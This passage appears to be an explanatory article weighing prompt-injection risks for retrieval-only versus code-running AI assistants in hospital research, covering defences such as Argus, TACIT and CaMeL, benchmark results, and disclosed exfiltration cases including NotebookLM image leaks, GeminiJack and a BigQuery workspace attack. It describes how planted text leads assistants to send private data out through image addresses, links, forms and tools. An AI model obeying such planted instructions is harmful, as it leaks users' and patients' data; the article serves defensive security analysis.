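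Later tests used deliberate attacks. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found weaknesses in the check, Anthropic strengthened it, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In Trajectory Labs' tests of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the check works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative because attacks succeeded more often without a check. Codex's automatic review cut their success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

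Anthropic hasn't published task completion rates with and without the check. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.4% per action would interrupt about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions. An interruption is usually minor, because the agent gets the reason for the block and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

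When an automatic check refers doubtful actions to a person, that person may still approve ones that should be rejected. In one group in Yan's study, a model screened the actions first and referred all seven excessive ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense when there are only a few important decisions a week and the reviewer has time to read each one.

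### Rules enforced by the operating system

Argus, a research system from November 2026, checks what a program does instead of how its code looks. It attaches to the Linux kernel, where it can intercept programs' system calls (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026, *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*).

Argus takes its rules from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to fix a test in one folder, programs may read and change files there. Argus doesn't allow programs to contact a web address that appears only in a file the agent has read. It pauses any attempt to send data over the network or change files outside the folder until it has checked the attempt against the request. It compares names and locations first, then asks a language model about any cases that remain unclear. It also tracks programs that have read sensitive files, so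 an attacker can't avoid the check by reading a key in one program and sending it from another. If Argus rejects an action, it stops the program responsible, and the agent can try a different approach.

The threat model is an attacker who knows how Argus works and controls material the agent reads, but can't alter the user's request or break into the operating-system kernel. Kashyap and colleagues tested 126 attack scenarios five times each and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

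| Model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | With Argus | Tasks completed without Argus | With Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

Argus only slightly reduces the number of completed tasks, although it raised false alarms in 27.9% of harmless runs with GLM-5.2. It did best against attacks that started unusual programs or stole credentials. When the hostile text was in a local file, a web page or search results, Argus and the model together stopped only 20% to 47% of attacks with every model except Opus 4.7. A poisoned codebook is a local file, so the average probably overstates how well Argus would protect the hospital.

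Notebooks would also need a different version of Argus. Argus follows the programs that an agent starts, but in Jupyter the notebook server starts the kernel, and the researcher's own cells run in the same process as the assistant's. If Argus stopped that process, the researcher would lose every variable in memory. Once the kernel had opened a file that the hospital had marked as sensitive, Argus would also treat all the kernel's later connections as suspicious, whether the researcher or the assistant wrote the cell.

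Kashyap and colleagues exclude attacks that use only permitted operations, such as writing false content to a file the user asked the agent to edit. The note about patients over 80 is an attack of this kind.

### Code that cannot send private data

A third approach makes certain leaks impossible to write. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a March 2026 system in which the assistant writes programs in a restricted form of Scala. To open a file or use the network, a program needs a capability, an unforgeable value that grants that access. The compiler checks each program before it runs and tracks which parts of the program could use which capabilities.

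TACIT puts private data in a wrapper. A program may apply a calculation to the wrapped data only if the calculation has no access to files, the network or anything else outside itself. The result comes back in a wrapper too, and only someone with permission can open it.

In the hospital, this would work as follows:

1. The software loads the patient table in a wrapper. The model can refer to the table but doesn't receive its rows.
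2. The model reads the codebook and believes a planted sentence that the analysis requires sending the table to an outside address.
3. It writes a program that calculates the two readmission rates and sends the table.
4. The compiler rejects the program, because the part that handles the patients' records would need to use the network. Nothing runs.
5. The model removes the sending step. The new program passes, and the researcher opens the wrapped result.

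The planted sentence has completely deceived the model, but the table still hasn't leaked, because the rule doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on anyone recognising the sentence as an attack. The threat model therefore includes a cloud model that actively works for the attacker. It assumes that the compiler, the software that runs the programs, and the library that wraps the data all work correctly, so an error in any of these could let the data leak. The protection also depends on the hospital marking the table as private.

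Odersky and colleagues report that the compiler reliably blocked leaks and that agents completed tasks with no significant loss in performance. Data analysis may be harder than these results suggest, because an assistant normally prints a few rows to find out what a column contains, and a cloud model couldn't do that with wrapped data. The hospital could let a local model handle the private rows, which TACIT allows. A larger obstacle is that researchers mostly use Python and its libraries, which nobody wrote with these restrictions in mind.

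According to Kashyap and colleagues, CaMeL, an earlier system from 2025, uses a special Python interpreter that records where each piece of data came from and applies rules about where it may go whenever the program calls a tool. It is designed to stop attackers who control what the agent reads but not what the user asks. In their tests with GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 54.8% of attacks and Argus stopped 61.1%. The agent completed 77.0% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 98.4% without a defence. They designed both Argus and the test, which used an agent that works through shell commands, so CaMeL might do better in a setting closer to its design. Still, many researchers would turn off a defence that made the agent fail about one more task in five.

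Neither system would detect a wrong analysis. If the model follows the false note about patients over 80, its program uses no network connection, opens no other file, and sends the results only to the researcher, who is allowed to see them. This breaks no rule about where data may go, so the compiler accepts the program and she receives the wrong rates. She would have a better chance of noticing the error if the program also reported how many patients remained after each step, because she could see the number fall from 50,000 to 38,000.

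## Retrieval-only assistants compared with those that run code

A hospital could avoid many of these controls by choosing a retrieval-only assistant, which can't run code. Without a code tool, the assistant is unlikely to alter the user's files, but reading a file may still cause harm, and an answer on a screen may still send data elsewhere. These risks weaken the usual argument for such assistants, which is that they only read and so can do nothing worse than get something wrong.

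### Both kinds read hostile text

A planted sentence in the codebook can reach the model in either kind of assistant. Retrieval offers one possible protection, because the software passes on only the passages that best match the user's question. To test this protection, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, planted malicious text in 11 standard document collections, some with millions of documents, and searched them with ordinary questions. The search never returned the text on its own, but returned it almost every time after they added a short phrase tuned to an expected question. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question.

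An attacker therefore has to guess roughly what the user will ask. This is hard in a company's archive but much easier in the researcher's notebook. She has only two sources and is certain to need the codebook's passage on the treatment column, so an attacker can put a hostile sentence there without tailoring it to her question.

### Leaks through the answer itself

An assistant with no network access of its own can still leak private data through the user's browser. A chat window is usually part of a web page, so if an answer contains an image, the browser fetches it from the address that the model wrote. A model that follows a planted instruction can put private data in that address, and the browser then sends the data to whoever runs the server.

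The security researcher Johann Rehberger found this flaw in NotebookLM in 2023. Willison's *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration* describes the product at that time as "effectively" a tool for building retrieval chatbots. *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps*, which Rehberger published on his blog Embrace The Red in April 2024, describes a test with a customer list in which one customer had put instructions in her own description field. When the user asked about that customer, the answer loaded an image and sent another customer's email address and code to an outside server. A second test extracted sales figures from a different document in the same notebook. A patient who wrote a comment in the hospital's survey might have been able to do the same.

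Rehberger reported the flaw to Google on 4 December 2023 and published it 132 days later. The flaw still worked then, though less reliably. Google fixed the image leak within days of publication.

Colab's Gemini chat had a similar flaw. Embrace The Red's *Google Colab AI* reports that Rehberger got around the developers' instruction telling the model not to show images. At first, an attack required the user to paste hostile text into the chat, because the model couldn't yet read the notebook. Google fixed the image leak before giving the model that access. Once the model could read the notebook, a hostile notebook could make the chat display a link that sent the notebook's code and the chat history to an attacker if the user clicked it. Colab showed a warning page before opening most outside links, but not links to Google's own sites, where anyone can host a small program that collects data.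 That route was still open when Rehberger wrote about it. Results printed under the cells were safe at the time, because Colab didn't include them in the model's input.

A much larger leak was possible in Gemini Enterprise, which can search an organisation's email, calendars and documents. The security company Noma published the flaw, named GeminiJack, in December 2025. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* explains that an attacker could share a document or send a calendar invitation containing instructions. When an employee later searched for something related, the assistant found the planted text, searched for whatever it named, such as the sales department's emails, and put the results in an image's address. The employee didn't have to open the document or click anything, and still received an answer to the original question. Gemini Enterprise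 can also automate work, but this attack used only its search and display.

Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma had described the flaw accurately (*Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*). SecurityWeek dates Noma's report to May 2025, while SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine (*Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*) give June. Google had fixed the flaw by November. Noma wrote on its blog that the fix solved the underlying confusion between instructions and content, but nobody has solved that problem in general. Google hasn't disclosed what it changed, so there is little reason to assume it did more than close this particular attack.

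Restricting images to trusted sites can fail for the same reason as an allowlist that includes GitHub, because attackers can also use a trusted site to collect data. In January, Willison (2026) described an attack on Superhuman AI, an email assistant that could load images from a Google site that also hosts online forms. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email led the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other messages to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

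A fairly simple remedy for these leaks is to have the software that displays answers block all outside images and show links as plain text. This doesn't depend on the model, and users lose little because a summary rarely needs pictures from other websites.

### What running code adds

If a company stops attackers from extracting data through an assistant's displayed answers, they are likely to try its tools. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that Google had filtered images in Gemini's answers and redirected links through its own site, so researchers at Tenable, a security company, looked for a tool that could send data instead. They found that Gemini's browsing tool could include private data in its request for a web page. The user would have seen nothing unusual, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), because the data was sent in the background. Google has fixed the flaw. An assistant that can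 browse the web but can't run code therefore has some of the risks of both retrieval-only assistants and those that run code.

An assistant that runs code can also compute, which matters most for large thefts. Without code, a model would have to write out all 2.5 million tokens of the patient table to leak it through image addresses. That would take about seven hours at 100 tokens a second, assuming the model could read the whole table. A program can copy the table with one line of code, search its fifty thousand rows for one person, or compress the data before sending it. Speed matters much less for a short secret such as the database key, but a retrieval-only assistant can reveal the key only if someone has put it in the sources.

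Code can also change files. Rehberger pointed out that planted text could make NotebookLM invent rows or leave real ones out of its answer. The researcher could find the error by opening her uploaded table, which would still be correct. But if code saves the table with rows missing, every later analysis starts from the damaged copy.

An assistant that runs queries with the user's credentials can also leak the user's data. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* (2026) describes a flaw in BigQuery, Google Cloud's service for analysing large databases. An attacker could share a workspace containing an assistant with hidden instructions. If the victim sent the assistant any message, even a greeting, it queried the victim's tables and put the results in the shared workspace, where the attacker could read them even if the victim left without saving.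 Tenable reported the flaw in December 2025, and Google responded in March 2026 by adding a warning to the interface. That seems a weak remedy, because people often approve requests they shouldn't.

Retrieval-only assistants can also misuse access, as happened with an employee's searches in the GeminiJack attack. But a search only finds material, while a database credential may also let an assistant that runs code change the data.

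Some effects of running code outlast the session. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* recommends letting an agent save working programs as reusable functions. This saves time, but if a planted instruction has affected one of those functions, the function can keep doing harm after the researcher has deleted the hostile file. In a retrieval-only assistant, deleting a hostile source should end its effect on answers, provided the researcher also clears any chat history or stored memory that repeats it.

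Chang and colleagues placed one poisoned email among many ordinary ones and asked a group of cooperating agents for a summary on a common topic. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the agents ran a Python script that sent out the user's login keys in up to 80% of trials. Current models would probably resist more often. But without a tool to run the script, even a model that followed the email's instructions could not have opened the keys. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval systems, concludes that agents make an attack's consequences worse, because corrupted material can lead to actions as well as wrong answers.

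### How code can keep data away from the model

The best argument for running code is that it can send the model less private data. A retrieval-only assistant has to give the model the passages it will answer from. If it sends 20 passages of 500 tokens each from the patient table, at about 50 tokens a row, the model receives the records of 200 patients. It still can't calculate the readmission rates, because those records are only 0.4% of the table's 50,000 rows and aren't a random sample, since the software selected them for their similarity to the question. A program can calculate the rates from all the rows and send the model just two percentages.

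Anthropic argues that agents connected to other services can use code to reduce the amount of data that passes through the model. In one of its examples, a program filters a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows and returns only five to the model. In another, an agent copies the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another. Without code, the transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens, but a program can copy it without passing it through the model at all. The software around the model can also replace names and email addresses with placeholders, then restore the real values when a program sends them to an approved system.

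Saha Roy, Hinze and colleagues (2026) describe CEDAR, a data analysis system built at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS. One agent chooses the next step, another writes explanations and a third writes Python. The Python runs on the user's data inside a container whose network access the operator can turn off. Saha Roy and colleagues state that only "snapshots and aggregate statistics" go to the language models.

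A snapshot can contain patient records, though. CEDAR gives the models the first 20 lines of output from each program that ran successfully and, if the latest program failed, the last 20 lines of its error message. If a program prints rows of the patient table, those 20 lines could be 20 people's records. CEDAR also limits the history it sends to 10,000 characters, but that is enough for about 50 records of 200 characters, and later steps can send different records. Saha Roy and colleagues don't describe any check that distinguishes averages from individual records. A hospital can avoid sending either to an outside company by using CEDAR with a local model, but the local model in the paper ran on a server with four large graphics cards.

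Other systems send rows before they run any code. Talk2Data, which Al Awad, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Tabular Data Analysis*, built to answer spoken or typed questions about tables, puts column names, value ranges and "a few sample rows" in the model's input. It does this even for questions that need no calculation. Its sandbox blocks files and network access, but the rows have already gone to the model by then. (Al Awad and colleagues used a model that an organisation can run itself.)

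*FACTS* (2025) presents a stricter design. The model receives the table's structure, such as the names of its columns, and writes database queries and a template for the summary. Local software runs the queries and fills in the template, so no value from the table reaches the model. This also prevents the model from detecting anything unexpected in the data, for example if the hospital had recorded some treatments as "1" and others as "one".

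Even a table's structure can be sensitive. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents that handle data, points out that table and column names reveal what an organisation records, and that queries and error messages can expose these names. A query can also contain private information, such as the name of the patient it searches for.

Summary statistics can also reveal facts about individuals. If ten patients on a ward have an average age of 71.3, and the average falls to 70 when a program leaves one of them out, the omitted patient is 83. Neither average reveals that age on its own, but an assistant that tries many subgroups may print both without anyone intending it.

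One test suggests that the risk from summaries can be low. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) presents AgentScore, a system in which a model builds medical checklists from column descriptions and summary statistics. The paper also reports an audit of whether an attacker could tell if a particular patient's record was in the data. The attacker scored 0.501 with the history of the agent's tool use and 0.507 with the final checklist, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The audit used a simulation without a language model, and it can't rule out stronger attacks. It also tested a system that never prints rows, whereas ordinary notebook assistants routinely print them.

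### Which answers are easier to check

A reader can check a retrieval-only assistant's citations without knowing any Python, but checking them won't reveal what the answer leaves out. For example, every citation in a summary comparing treatments may be correct even if the assistant missed the one paper that found no difference between them.

Code leaves a record of the whole calculation. CEDAR can export its work as a Jupyter notebook, and Talk2Data shows users the code it ran, so a colleague can rerun either on the same data without asking the model again. But rerunning code confirms only that it gives the same number, so it won't reveal an analytical error that produces a wrong number without an error message. Somebody still has to read the code to find such errors, and a researcher who can't read Python may find a cited summary easier to check than a regression.

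### What AgentSecBench measured

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) tested both leaks from retrieved documents and misuse of tools. With no defence, a secret leaked in 3 of 16 runs and the model chose a forbidden tool in 15 of 16. The study's design doesn't support the conclusion that tools are five times as dangerous as retrieval.

The study has three tests with eight tasks each. In the retrieval test, the model's input includes one customer's document, another customer's secret, and a planted comment containing a request for the secret. In the tool test, a tool's output lists a forbidden action as the next step. In the third test, a document's footer contains an instruction to print a certain marker instead of just summarising the text. Alpay and Alpay ran every task with and without the attack, under six defence settings, on two models, for 576 runs in total. No secret, marker or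 forbidden action appeared in any run without an attack. The table gives the number of attacks that succeeded, out of 16.

| Defence | Followed the footer | Leaked the secret | Chose the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Labels that mark untrusted text as data | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| A filter for suspicious lines | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Removing other customers' secrets | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Removing forbidden tools from the text | 0 | 3 | 0 |
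| Combined defences | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tests aren't directly comparable, because each uses different text and protects something different. No tool ran in any of them. The model only had to print a forbidden tool's name to "choose" it. The footer test also asked the model only to print something, yet the attack never succeeded in the runs without a defence. The gap between 0 and 15 therefore can't come from the ability to run code. It may come from the wording, since the tool test presented the forbidden action as a way to satisfy the user.

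The models were also tiny by current standards, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial assistants. The comparison between defences is more useful. When the hostile text was labelled but left in the model's input, the secret leaked in more runs than before, although with only 16 runs the increase could be chance. Removing the secret before it reached the model stopped the leak completely. This was almost inevitable, because a model can't copy text it never received, but it applies equally to retrieval-only assistants and those that run code.

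*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison by measuring leaks from an assistant's memory, retrieved documents and tools under one protocol. The attacker is a user who asks for private material, not someone who plants text in a file. Memory leaked almost completely. Retrieved documents leaked often, but usually only in part. Leaks through tools depended heavily on the model's provider and on which outputs the attacker could see, such as the results a tool returned. A researcher can partly control which outputs are visible in a shared notebook by clearing the printed output before she shares the file.

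Results for current models also do not support a simple ranking. *AgentCIScope* (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent software. With Claude Opus 5, private information leaked less often in Claude Code than in OpenClaw. With GPT-6 Astra, it leaked less often in OpenClaw than in agents built with OpenAI's own toolkit. Repeating the tasks exposed leaks that a single run had missed.

A fair test would compare assistants that differ only in whether they can run code, with the same model, documents, secret and planted text, and would count how often the secret reached an outsider. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the argument that running code is more dangerous rests mainly on what code can do and on individual flaws, not on measured leak rates.

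### The two kinds side by side

The table describes typical products. Many assistants fall between the two columns, especially those that can search the web.

| | Retrieval-only assistant | Code-running assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | Passages from the user's sources | The same, plus program output, error messages and downloaded packages |
| Data sent to the model | The passages it answers from | Whatever programs print, from two percentages to whole records |
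| Possible actions | Writes an answer, which may be false or misleading | Also calculates, changes files and uses any credentials within reach |
| Outward channels | Images and links in the answer, and the connection to the model | The same, plus any network route open to the code and any files it creates |
| What persists | Sources, and sometimes the chat history | The same, plus altered files, saved functions and variables in the kernel |
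| How to check it | Read the cited passages, then look for omissions | Read and rerun the code, then compare row counts |

### Choosing an assistant for the task

A retrieval-only assistant is enough for the researcher to summarise thirty published papers on hospital readmissions, because the task involves little arithmetic and she can follow each citation to its source. The papers are public, so a leak would do her almost no harm. She should still keep the patient table out of that notebook, because the NotebookLM flaw let text in one document expose data from another. She should also keep papers she is reviewing in confidence in a separate notebook.

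She has to check that the product is retrieval-only. Gemini Notebook was retrieval-only until mid-2026, when Google placed a cloud computer "between the retrieval layer and the output", as PPC Land puts it. A hospital that approved Gemini Notebook in 2025 may have approved a product quite different from the one its staff now use.

An assistant has to run code to fit a regression. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how treatment affects readmission after adjusting for age and sex. The calculation uses every row, so an assistant that retrieves only 200 rows can't do it properly, though its model could still write a convincing table of coefficients. An assistant that runs code in a closed sandbox, with only the columns needed for the regression, is a much better choice.

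If she can read Python, she could give a chat assistant the column names and their meanings, ask it for a program, and run the program herself. The model receives no patient records unless she pastes in output or an error message that contains them. However, the assistant can't run and correct the code automatically, and the program has all her permissions if she runs it outside a sandbox. These drawbacks are acceptable for one standard regression, which may take only a dozen lines.

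Many real tasks mix the two. The researcher might want to compare her hospital's readmission rates with those in the thirty papers. One assistant with the papers, the patient table and a network connection could do the whole job, but it would also meet all three conditions for data theft. She can divide the work instead:

1. A retrieval-only assistant finds four figures in each paper, such as the number of patients and the number readmitted, with a citation for each.
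2. She checks the figures against the citations and saves them in a table that accepts only numbers.
3. A code-running assistant in a closed sandbox compares that table with the patient data.

Allowing only numbers in step 2 provides most of the security. A planted sentence in one of the papers can't pass through a column that holds only numbers, so it never reaches the assistant that can read the patient records. She still has to check the numbers, because a false one can get through. If the assistant copies each figure correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 120 are right is about 9%. Checking all of them would take two hours at a minute per figure.
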